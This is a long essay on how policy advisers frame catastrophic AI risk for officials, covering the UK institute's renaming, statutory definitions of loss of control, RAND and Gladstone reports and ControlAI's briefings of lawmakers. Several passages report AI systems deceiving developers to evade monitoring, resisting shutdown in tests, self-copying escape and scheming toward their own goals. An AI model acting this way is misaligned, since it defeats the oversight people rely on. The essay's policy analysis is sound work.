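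On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the name reflected the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

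The two statements can't both be the whole truth. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it gave it a range of risks to cover, from bias and misinformation to complete loss of control. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the narrower approach could leave unaddressed a range of harms the government had promised to tackle. Kyle answered in the ministerial statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), published by the UK Parliament, that other parts of his department dealt with bias.

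*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, raised a different objection. It pointed out that English speakers tend to use "safety" for things that may be faulty and "security" for protection against an attacker. Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. Every harm on the British list had a perpetrator. But an AI system running a power grid or a financial market could fail disastrously without anyone attacking it, and the Center noted that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to shutdown. It compared worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

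This argument is good against the word but weaker against the institute. Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament that the institute would be critical to dealing with risks that might come "from the models themselves", a warning he cited from Bengio's 2025 safety report. The institute kept working on the problem, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research. Bias was dropped from the remit, while loss of control stayed in it but disappeared from the headline. That suits a minister who already understands the issue, but a successor who knows the institute only by its name and press releases might reasonably ask why it spends money on alignment.

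The United States also dropped "safety", but didn't adopt "security". In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to evaluate foreign adversaries' AI systems. The Center for AI Policy had thought that American policymakers might be tempted to copy the British name, and didn't mind if they did, as long as the American institute kept working on both misuse and faults in the systems themselves. "Demonstrable" is arguably a more awkward word than "security" for anyone worried about loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate the most serious cases in advance.

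### Loss of control and resilience

"Loss of control" covers an AI system that malfunctions without anyone intending harm, but not a terrorist's use of a system that obeys him perfectly. Officials use the term loosely, so the wording in statutes is useful. AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report, and two of them deal directly with control. One is a loss of control that causes death or injury. The other is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator can act on these without estimating the chance of human extinction.

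Defining loss of control as a model "evading" control leaves out cases where people give control up, such as a bank or an army handing over its decisions step by step because the machine is faster. It is also not obvious which part of government should handle loss of control, since the developer's own staff are the people most likely to witness it. The term suggests measures such as shutdown mechanisms, tests for deception and supervision of what companies do with models before release. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

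"Resilience" means the ability to absorb a shock and recover. Emergency planners, hospital managers and infrastructure regulators already work on it, and they can prepare for a failure without agreeing on its cause. The Center for AI Policy used the word in the title of an article about emergency services overwhelmed by AI-generated incidents. The term brings to mind backup systems, manual controls and rehearsals, and few people object to it because using it doesn't involve accusing any company.

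A briefing on resilience leaves out prevention and any harm from which nobody recovers, so it would give an official no reason to stop a dangerous model from being built. But resilience can make control more practical. A government can much more easily order a data centre to shut down if the hospitals that depend on it can work without it for a week.

### How severe security language can be

Advisers often use "security" because it sounds more sober than "extinction". *Superintelligence Strategy* shows that the message needn't be milder. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement.

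Hendrycks and colleagues name rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as threats to national security. They assume that every government wants to survive. A state that races to build superintelligence puts all the others in danger if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate them if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to wreck the project first, by sabotaging training runs, launching cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and claim that it already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they propose that states make data centres more transparent, build them far from cities and tell each other how they would escalate.

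Less than two years after the extinction statement, the director of the group behind it was discussing military strikes in a paper that used the vocabulary of defence officials. The paper also dismisses voluntary industry pauses, on the grounds that they can't change governments' interest in military dominance. An organisation that chooses security terms to avoid alarming people should check which remedies are associated with those terms.

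### Does a security frame lower standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think the frame itself is dangerous. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), their paper, starts with how engineers decide that a reactor or an aircraft is safe enough. Someone first has to set a risk threshold, the level of risk above which people must act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts should measure the risk and that in a democracy society should decide how much to accept.

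No government has set such a threshold for AI. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead. They invoke a race with China, or existential risk, to argue that falling behind would be worse than deploying an unreliable system. Terms with strict meanings in engineering, such as "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use), take on looser ones. An army may then buy a system that looks certified but has weaknesses an adversary could exploit, and soldiers and civilians bear the risk. Lower military standards can also lead to lower civilian ones.

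*Superintelligence Strategy* gives them some support. Besides deterrence, it recommends adopting AI-enabled weapons and bringing AI into military command, though it says this should be done "carefully" and with people keeping meaningful control. The California and New York laws have a related gap. Both exclude lawful activity of the federal government from "catastrophic risk", so a lawful military deployment falls outside the definition however many people it endangers.

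The British case is less clear. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treats the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to using frontier AI in defence. The government's press release described the partnership's purpose as assessing the risks of frontier AI, which is nearly the opposite of adopting it. But it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, to explore using AI in public services. A government has a conflict of interest when it tests a company's products and also wants to use them, though the word "security" didn't create that conflict.

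Security agencies can also do some things well that no other agency can. They know which details of a weapon are secret, can test for them privately, and have experience catching foreign spies who might steal a model, all of which a consumer regulator lacks. Starr's career suggests that the security frame is compatible with strict standards, because he worked out his thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union. His example fits a narrower version of the objection, that urgency weakens standards when nobody has set a limit. Going back to talk of extinction wouldn't help, since Khlaaf and Myers West blame that for weakening standards too. An organisation that uses security language could instead ask, in the same briefing, what failure rate the government will accept and who will decide.

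### One claim in three vocabularies

The official from the earlier example is drafting a law on testing AI models. Her visitors want to tell her that developers can't yet rule out an advanced system copying itself to outside computers, hiding from the people who monitor it and pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

An argument framed around extinction might be: "An AI system that escapes its developers could eventually kill everyone, and nobody knows how to prevent that." This supports a ban on building superintelligence, an international treaty and a power to stop training before a model is finished. It also supports a power to block unsafe models, which is included in a Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It doesn't give much reason for a 15-day reporting deadline or a million-dollar fine, both of which look absurd beside the danger.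 Tests that begin only when a company is ready to sell its model also make little sense, because the system might escape earlier.

The catastrophic-risk version could follow the statutes: "A model that evades its developer's control could kill more than 50 people, or do a billion dollars of damage, in one incident." The reports and fines now have a purpose, as do outside evaluators, published safety plans and the duty of care in the same Senate draft. She could still justify blocking a particular model that failed its tests, but the claim no longer supports a treaty or a ban on a whole class of future systems. She might even conclude that compulsory insurance would be enough, since companies already insure against very large losses.

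For a security audience, the visitors might say: "An AI system outside its developer's control could attack our power grid as a hostile state would, and a hostile state could steal such a system." This framing supports guarding models against theft, tracking advanced chips, testing with classified knowledge and giving operators a reliable way to shut a system down. It also makes public incident reports harder to defend, because an enemy could read them. The official may also see no reason to restrain an American company with good security and loyal staff, even though the original claim was about that kind of company.

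Her visitors can fix this version with a point from Hendrycks and colleagues, who count a state's accidental loss of control over its own AI as a threat to every state. They would need to add only one sentence in the meeting: "This could happen at an American company that nobody has attacked." That gives her a reason to test domestic models for deception and escape, as well as for help with weapons.

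## Setting the tone of reports and testimony

Officials can question an adviser in a meeting, but they usually read a report alone and may forward it to colleagues who have never met its writers. How worried these readers become depends on the text. Writers control this mainly through five choices: where they put the worst outcome, whether they present it as their own view or someone else's, how they express its probability, how they present the benefits of AI alongside the harms, and whether their recommendations are big enough for the danger they describe. Word choice matters too, but two documents that both discuss human extinction can leave an official with opposite impressions.

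### Two statements to one Senate forum

On 6 December 2023, four US senators, led by Chuck Schumer, held an expert forum called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The title already referred to doomsday, so no participant had to be the first to raise it.

In the opening summary of his five-page submission, Malo Bourgon (2023), MIRI's chief executive, warned that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current knowledge would lead to a loss of control. The words "human extinction" come on the third page, after he explains how developers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them. There he gave MIRI's own assessment that extinction was "the most likely outcome" of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone has solved alignment. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton twice, but only on why people might fail to control or understand these systems. A senator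 who read only the summary would not have learned that MIRI considered extinction the most likely outcome.

Bourgon gave no percentage, but he explained what his claim depended on. He said that AI systems at the time posed no existential threat and that it was hard to predict when more dangerous ones would arrive. His confidence varied, though. In the summary he wrote that loss of control "will result", but two pages later he called it only "likely" without global checks on AI development.

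He described the benefits before the dangers, writing that well-aligned machines could create a "radically more prosperous future". He then mentioned that his wife's graphic design business looked likely to fail because of AI image generators. An official who doubts the extinction argument can still believe that story, which also shows that the writer has noticed ordinary harms.

His recommendations range from a registry of advanced chips to an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. Governments would need to know where the chips are to enforce such a ban, so the registry matters even though it looks small beside the threat of extinction. The summary is again the weak part, because it describes steps that the United States could take today and that would "sharply mitigate" the risks, while the body calls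 the task a tall order requiring unprecedented global coordination.

Hodan Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, raised the worst outcome sooner. On her first page of argument, she defined existential harms as those that would annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. She introduced them as fears about "God-like AI", a phrase she took from an article by the investor Ian Hogarth, and described three ways they could "hypothetically" arise: accidents, misuse and disruption of the balance between nuclear powers. Her definition is as severe as anything in Bourgon's statement, but she presented these harms to senators as other people's fears.

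Omaar then compared the fears with an earlier scare that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The comparison is memorable, but one false alarm gives senators little evidence about whether the next will be false, and Omaar herself conceded that policymakers couldn't know which AI experts were right. She also complained that apocalyptic religious language gets in the way of serious discussion, though she had used the label "God-like AI" herself when she set out the dangers.

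She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and decide in advance whom to notify if someone built it. AI companies could join voluntarily. The proposal is proportionate to a danger that may never appear, but if Bourgon was right, the institute would raise the alarm after the dangerous system existed. Both writers asked for about as much as their beliefs justified, so a senator could infer what each of them believed from the remedies they proposed.

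### Extinction in the first line, or nowhere

The July 2025 Brookings commentary opens with three summary points. It names extinction in the first, and in the third it says that AI might pose extreme risks but that more urgent harms should come first. An official who reads about extinction therefore learns within about ten seconds that the commentary gives other harms priority.

The reassurance rests almost entirely on a forecast. The commentary cites a survey by a professional association in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. But their answers didn't address when general intelligence would arrive, or how soon someone might find a better approach. The commentary also accepts that developing such systems before progress on alignment "seems to be extremely risky". It recommends continued research on misbehaving models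 but offers no plan for what to do if a company develops general intelligence early. Once events made the forecast look wrong, officials had nothing else in the commentary to use. It would have stayed useful for longer if it had said which developments would change its advice.

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet of May 2026, doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential". Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim wrote it for the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington, to accompany a longer report that the Federation was about to publish with the Future of Life Institute. The institute's partnership in such a quiet document is striking, because it had asked in its 2023 letter whether AI might replace humanity.

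The booklet opens with the benefits of AI for government and the economy, then covers cyberattacks, manipulated information, weapons of mass destruction and military escalation, and then turns to the worst case. It says "some analysts" suggest that self-improving AI "may yield systems vastly more capable than humans", which may not be controllable and could pose risks "at a global scale". Those two sentences contain a "some", a "suggesting", three uses of "may" and a "could", but don't say what would happen to anyone. An official can't tell whether the analysts mean a financial crisis or human extinction without following a footnote, which few officials will do.

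Each of those hedges is defensible on its own. Reddie and his colleagues were also writing for officials who disagree about what AI is, so they fairly set out three views: that AI is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but normal technology, and that it may become superintelligent. They also suggest questions officials can ask anyone advocating a policy, including what evidence would change that person's mind and whether that evidence is likely to arrive while there is still time to act. Asking those questions would have exposed the weakness in the Brookings forecast.

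The recommendations are meant to work under all three views. They include better testing, indicators of sudden advances in capability, help for cyber defenders and preparation for failures. But the booklet says people who expect superintelligence think the danger requires a "revolutionary regulatory approach", and none of these measures is revolutionary. The early-warning indicators come closest, because the booklet recommends that governments tie them to decision points, but it doesn't suggest what a government should decide if the indicators show a sudden advance.

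A document with a frightening title can still be practical. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) consists largely of research questions about different ways the world might govern AI, such as what would make each one viable and what success would look like. Officials who read it will find plenty to work on, but some won't open it because of the title.

### When "very hard" sounds like "unlikely"

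RAND also used the word "extinction" in the title of its May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. They counted only complete extinction, not the collapse of civilisation.

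The RAND team examined three ways AI might cause human extinction. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads were used. Engineered diseases were harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone if something then hunted down the isolated communities. Lastly, releasing a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team called this a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

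To cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that goal, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concluded that this would be very hard but not impossible. Listing the conditions is a good way to handle an extreme claim soberly, because readers can check each one and challenge any they doubt.

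The summary of the result is easier to misread. The Sociable reported that AI was currently "unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, but the team had studied how hard this would be and did not estimate how likely it was. Difficulty depends on who attempts the task, and people who fear superintelligence expect it to do things that humans find very hard. Vermeer also wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and later that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities. Both can be true, because an AI that nobody meant to build could still kill on purpose. An official who remembers only the first statement may think the danger requires a person who intends harm.

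A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argued that the RAND team had overlooked how much easier killing becomes once an AI controls a population. The AI could order some people to kill others, as governments have done in past genocides, and it would have no reason to hurry. The argument assumes that the AI has already taken over, a step many officials doubt. But it does show that a study limited to methods of killing can miss how an AI could use political control to cause extinction.

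Vermeer was sceptical of forecasts that put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and doubted that they helped policymakers. That position is reasonable, but it weakened his case against shutting AI development down. He argued that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Nobody can weigh those benefits against extinction without at least a rough idea of how likely extinction is. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the dangerous gases, watching for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. These fit the three methods well, and the first three recommendations would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless.

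Other researchers put the number first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports what 272 experts thought in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the finding that 18 of the 24 carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years if nothing changes. An official can use this finding because it gives a probability, a time frame and a condition. But it summarises opinions, and she could mistake it for a measurement. The sentence on its own also doesn't specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. A 10% chance would be worrying at California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but it would mean something very different if the experts had a million deaths in mind.

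"Non-zero" may be the vaguest way to state a probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported in September that AI researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The phrase could describe a chance of one in three or one in a billion. It frightens people who hear "chance of AI killing off humanity" and gives officials nothing to plan around.

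### Recommending what could pass

Writers often choose remedies that a government might accept, and readers then take these as advice on what would be enough. The RAND report *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) shows how this can happen. It names severe dangers, including bioweapons and loss of human control, and examines which laws and policies might give AI developers reasons to make these dangers less likely.

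In January and February 2025, researchers surveyed 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy online using the Delphi method, which questions a panel over several rounds so that members can reconsider their answers. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 11 categories of measure for desirability and feasibility. They had little enthusiasm for most of them, and their doubts about feasibility grew as the study went on. They rated two categories highest, incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards. They gave the lowest ratings to compulsory audits, compulsory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

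Romanosky and colleagues advised decision-makers to concentrate on measures that don't need the federal government, such as disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. This is reasonable advice on where to spend effort in 2025. But "most promising" can mean either the best available or good enough, and for a danger like loss of human control, the best available measures may fall far short of good enough. They did say that even the most promising approaches have limitations, but a lobbyist quoting the study to a legislator is likely to leave that out.

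The panel was also small, and it met around the start of Donald Trump's second term, more than a year before RAND published its answers on 25 March 2026. Two days later, New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act, which requires incident reports. The signing fits the study's suggestion that progress might come from the states, but it shows how quickly judgements about feasibility can go out of date. A report should print the date of such judgements next to them.

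Another RAND report, *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, avoids some of this confusion by stating its limits. It lists things that businesses and civil society can do under existing legal and market conditions. It claims that these can make up for gaps in government action "in some cases", so officials who read it know that they still have work to do.

RAND has also published work with the opposite emphasis. The summary of *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) warns that ideas which now seem infeasible or unnecessary may look urgent in hindsight. The paper advises national security leaders to debate competing strategies "with humility and caution" and be ready to adapt their plans. The title is much more alarming than this advice, so someone who sees only the title in a reading list would expect a very different document.

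### Gladstone AI and the State Department

Gladstone AI, an advisory firm of four people, wrote the best-known government-commissioned report on catastrophic AI risk. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris had been briefing American officials since 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were serious but said another department was responsible for them. The brothers eventually found a State Department bureau that dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. It invited bids for a report in October 2022, and Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. The firm delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it two weeks later.

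Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote the executive summary of *Defense in Depth* in language that suited their client. In the first sentence, they acknowledge that AI has brought great opportunities, then warn of "weapons of mass destruction-like" risks. They mention extinction only in a footnote, which defines catastrophic risks as those "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". They were blunter in the full report, where they wrote that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species" (quoted by CNN).

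Harris and colleagues presented the dangers as their own conclusion, supported by conversations with more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and elsewhere. They gave no probability of catastrophe and admitted that its timing and degree were highly uncertain. Instead, they offered planners the "breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train from scratch a system as good as the current best. Their example set of rules aimed to keep it at 18 months for a model like GPT-4. Arms-control officials already used "breakout" for the time a country would need to make material for a nuclear bomb, so readers at the State Department could discuss the idea without first agreeing on the odds of extinction.

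Harris and colleagues recommended measures on the scale of the danger they described: emergency safeguards within one to three years, a new agency that could license advanced AI, criminal as well as civil liability, and eventually an international agency. According to TIME, the full report called on Congress to outlaw training above a set amount of computing power, perhaps just above that used for the leading models of the day, and suggested that publishing the inner workings of powerful models might be punishable by prison. Harris and colleagues also wrote that some of their recommendations might be flawed and that too much regulation could harm innovation.

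The first page carries a disclaimer that the authors' views "do not reflect the views of" the State Department or the government. Such disclaimers are routine in commissioned research, but this one had little effect on the headlines, and the commission made the warning sound official to the public. TIME's headline began with what the United States "must" do and ended with "Government-Commissioned Report Says". Fox Business also mentioned the government's role in its headline, *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but stressed that it didn't represent the government's views.

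Moving extinction to a footnote didn't keep it out of the coverage either. GZERO Media put it in the title of its interview with Jeremie Harris, *Avoiding extinction*. The trade press was calmer. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* described "practical measures" against emerging threats. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg (2024) in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* that he found both "a lot of hype" and "a lot of real-world threats". The interview's headline called the report "a good plan".

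Greg Allen of CSIS, who had received a summary from TIME, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on large training runs without some kind of outside shock. He pointed out that American policy used computing thresholds to decide which companies had to disclose more, and had never made training above them illegal. The report was supposed to inform the State Department's decision on whether to add AI to the list of risks that the bureau monitored, but the department didn't answer when TIME asked whether it had decided to do so. The report's third author, Mark Beall, had left Gladstone. On the day the report came out, he launched a political action committee to promote AI safety legislation, which gave sceptics a reason to read the plan as part of a campaign.

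Allen objected to the ban, which suggests that the word "extinction" was not what defeated the plan. A report that made the same proposals without mentioning extinction would probably have met the same resistance, and it would have offered less justification for them. Willis and colleagues had an easier task, because a law already required their client to consider such dangers and they only had to advise risk managers, whereas Gladstone had to tell its client what the whole government should do.

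### Repairing a draft

The think-tank staff who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% may want to leave a two-page note with their official after the meeting. A cautious first draft could begin, "Some experts have suggested that advanced AI could potentially pose significant risks in certain circumstances." Several careful editors can produce a sentence like this by each adding one qualification. It would be equally true of many everyday products, and no evidence could prove it wrong.

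Each hedge should express a particular doubt. A policy organisation could write: "We think there is roughly a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe within twenty years, most likely because people lose control of it. Many informed people think the risk is much lower." An official who reads this knows who believes what and can ask why the estimates differ.

A colleague who worries that nobody will read the note may put "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn" at the top of two pages about testing procedures. The official will look for the evidence, find a discussion of laboratory access, and trust the rest of the note less. The staff should either add a paragraph on how a loss of control could kill people or write a heading about testing. Before sending the note, they could ask someone who hasn't read the body to list the summary's claims, then check that the body supports each one. Bourgon's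 promise of steps that would sharply reduce the risk would probably have failed that check.

If a draft warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe and ends by recommending a working group and further research, the recommendation looks absurd, and the official may decide that the staff don't believe their own number. The staff don't need to demand a worldwide ban to be consistent. They can keep a modest request if they explain its limits: "Testing before release would not remove this danger. It would give you earlier warning of it, and the law should let the regulator stop a release when a model fails."

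## Briefing lawmakers and their staff

In a meeting, an adviser can hear a misunderstanding and correct it. The most detailed public account of meetings about severe AI risk comes from the campaign group ControlAI. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by ControlAI policy adviser García Martínez, describes meetings with members of UK legislatures between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first briefings up to February 2026. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence and cites these meetings when asking for donations, so its numbers need checking. Her description of the meetings is specific enough for another organisation to run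 its own in the same way.

### Before the meeting

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using ChatGPT for basic tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have no staff. A briefer should therefore assume that nobody in the office has read anything in advance.

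ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then found that emailing strangers worked better than she had expected. Many accepted a 45-minute briefing because they had no other way to learn the subject. She kept writing to people who didn't reply because she thought a message had to be near the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says that nobody got angry and some thanked her.

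She recommends checking before each meeting what the parliamentarian has said about AI in Hansard, the official record of debates, and any related campaigns they lead. She tries out new arguments on staffers first, because they ask more questions than their bosses and say frankly what they haven't understood. Printed material helps too. *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, a kit Torres prepared for meetings in Washington, has a four-page briefing to leave behind and a one-page sheet for the briefer's own use.

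### The first mention of extinction

García Martínez once declined an MP's offer of coffee because the queue was long and the meeting was already late. Her colleague accepted, and explained afterwards that visitors who have time only for their talking points look like salespeople who will leave once they have what they want. She now accepts such offers and asks about the parliamentarian's concerns before raising her own.

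Lawmakers can have very different views of AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* describes a meeting of American House members at which Maxwell Frost worried that in ten years "the house is on fire" because Congress had failed to set guardrails. Eric Burlison compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. A briefer could discuss severe risks with Frost immediately, but would first have to give Burlison a reason to think about them.

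When García Martínez raises extinction risk with parliamentarians, she quotes the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of people who signed it. She says an adviser who instead tells them "AI poses an extinction risk" will probably be asked "How so?" and then have to prove an extraordinary claim to someone who has never heard of her. García Martínez explains who Hinton and Bengio are and points out the heads of the big AI companies. The parliamentarian reads down the list and sometimes remarks that even Bill Gates is there. García Martínez then says that she was also uncomfortable when she saw that the people building the technology had signed, and wanted to know what worried them. That leads into an explanation of how companies develop AI.

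In this version, the adviser uses the attributed claim to get a hearing, but she still has to make the argument herself. The statement gives no probability, so she shouldn't imply one by citing the famous names. She also needs an answer ready in case she is asked what she thinks. García Martínez tells other advocates to say what they sincerely believe, and says that hiding a belief in extinction risk helps nobody.

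Quoting an authority also works when the risk is loss of control, and the best person to quote may be someone on the listener's own side. García Martínez quotes the Munich speech in which Peter Kyle, then Labour's Technology Secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". A Labour MP would have found this harder to dismiss than the same words from a campaigner. The quotation is also easy to check, which matters if the MP later repeats it in a debate.

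### Explaining the danger in plain words

Terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" are likely to confuse a newcomer, so García Martínez replaces them with descriptions of what they mean. For example, a briefer could say that in a safety test an AI system tried to stop people from shutting it down, instead of saying that a model is capable of scheming.

Even the plain version can fail if it comes too early. In replies to readers of her first account on LessWrong (posted as leticiagarcia, 2025), García Martínez says people are often confused because they assume an engineer must have programmed whatever an AI system does. Someone who believes this will blame a deceptive AI on a bad engineer, and may suggest a rule against programming machines to deceive. She therefore explains first that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they make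 an AI model by feeding large amounts of data to a network that learns patterns from it, and they can learn little about how the finished network works by looking inside it. After that explanation, a parliamentarian can see how a system might do something that nobody at the company intended.

Briefers discover some other assumptions only by asking. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, its board would stop it. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always work perfectly, since most people will see that they don't. Some listeners think a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. She answers that it only has to work out that the strategy its developers intended isn't the best way to reach its own long-term goals.

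A parliamentarian who supports a campaign will have to defend it to constituents and journalists in her own words, so she needs an argument she can remember. One LessWrong reader passed on advice from civil servants to explain things as if to a 12-year-old and to make one key point, or at most two.

García Martínez's comparison of AI with other dangerous industries is easy to remember. Engineers must show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it, so AI companies should have to meet a similar standard. One risk she mentions is that the conversation drifts to bridges. Another is that the comparison can support a stricter policy than the briefer wants. Engineers know how to test a bridge, but there is no agreed test for showing that a superintelligent system is safe. If companies must prove safety first and can't, the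 argument supports a ban, and an adviser who wants only compulsory testing should say so.

She also brings evidence that voters care. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned, 87% of respondents in Britain supported making developers prove their systems safe before release. She usually brings recent newspaper articles too, and parliamentarians ask to keep them more often than not.

By autumn 2026, briefers could cite documented incidents as well as laboratory tests. According to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about an attack on the company Hugging Face that had started with one of OpenAI's own tests. Briefers can use such an incident as evidence that AI systems sometimes do serious things their developers didn't intend. It is very little evidence about the probability of extinction,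 and they should say so before a sceptical listener does.

### Three common objections

Some parliamentarians suspect that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that scientists such as Hinton and Bengio give the same warning, that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. These are good reasons to think the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and an adviser who stops there is still asking parliamentarians to take someone's word for it. The adviser could instead say, "You're right to discount what the chief executives tell you. Let me show you what happened when outside researchers tested their systems."

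The second objection comes from experience with chatbots. A staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". An adviser can agree that many people find AI disappointing, then explain that the warning is mainly about systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, which companies are spending billions to build. Concrete examples of worrying behaviour help more than general claims about progress. Demonstrations of AI's abilities are less reliable, because someone who watches it write an excellent speech may only conclude that her office should buy it. The adviser still has to explain why developers might be unable to control a more powerful version.

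Other listeners accept the danger but think that nothing can be done. García Martínez heard, for example, that governments hadn't even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet, so they could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. She replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so the time to act is before. That is a reason for urgency, but it doesn't show that action would work. A better reply would add that rules for social media have to deal with what millions of users post, whereas only a limited number of companies can afford to train the most powerful models. ControlAI's proposal, as she described it to LessWrong readers, would require a licence to train any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. A specific proposal like this lets a lawmaker raise specific doubts, such as whether it would pass or whether other countries would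 copy it.

### Making a request and following up

Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" He said he could go home well informed and still not know what to do. She now mentions next steps earlier in her meetings.

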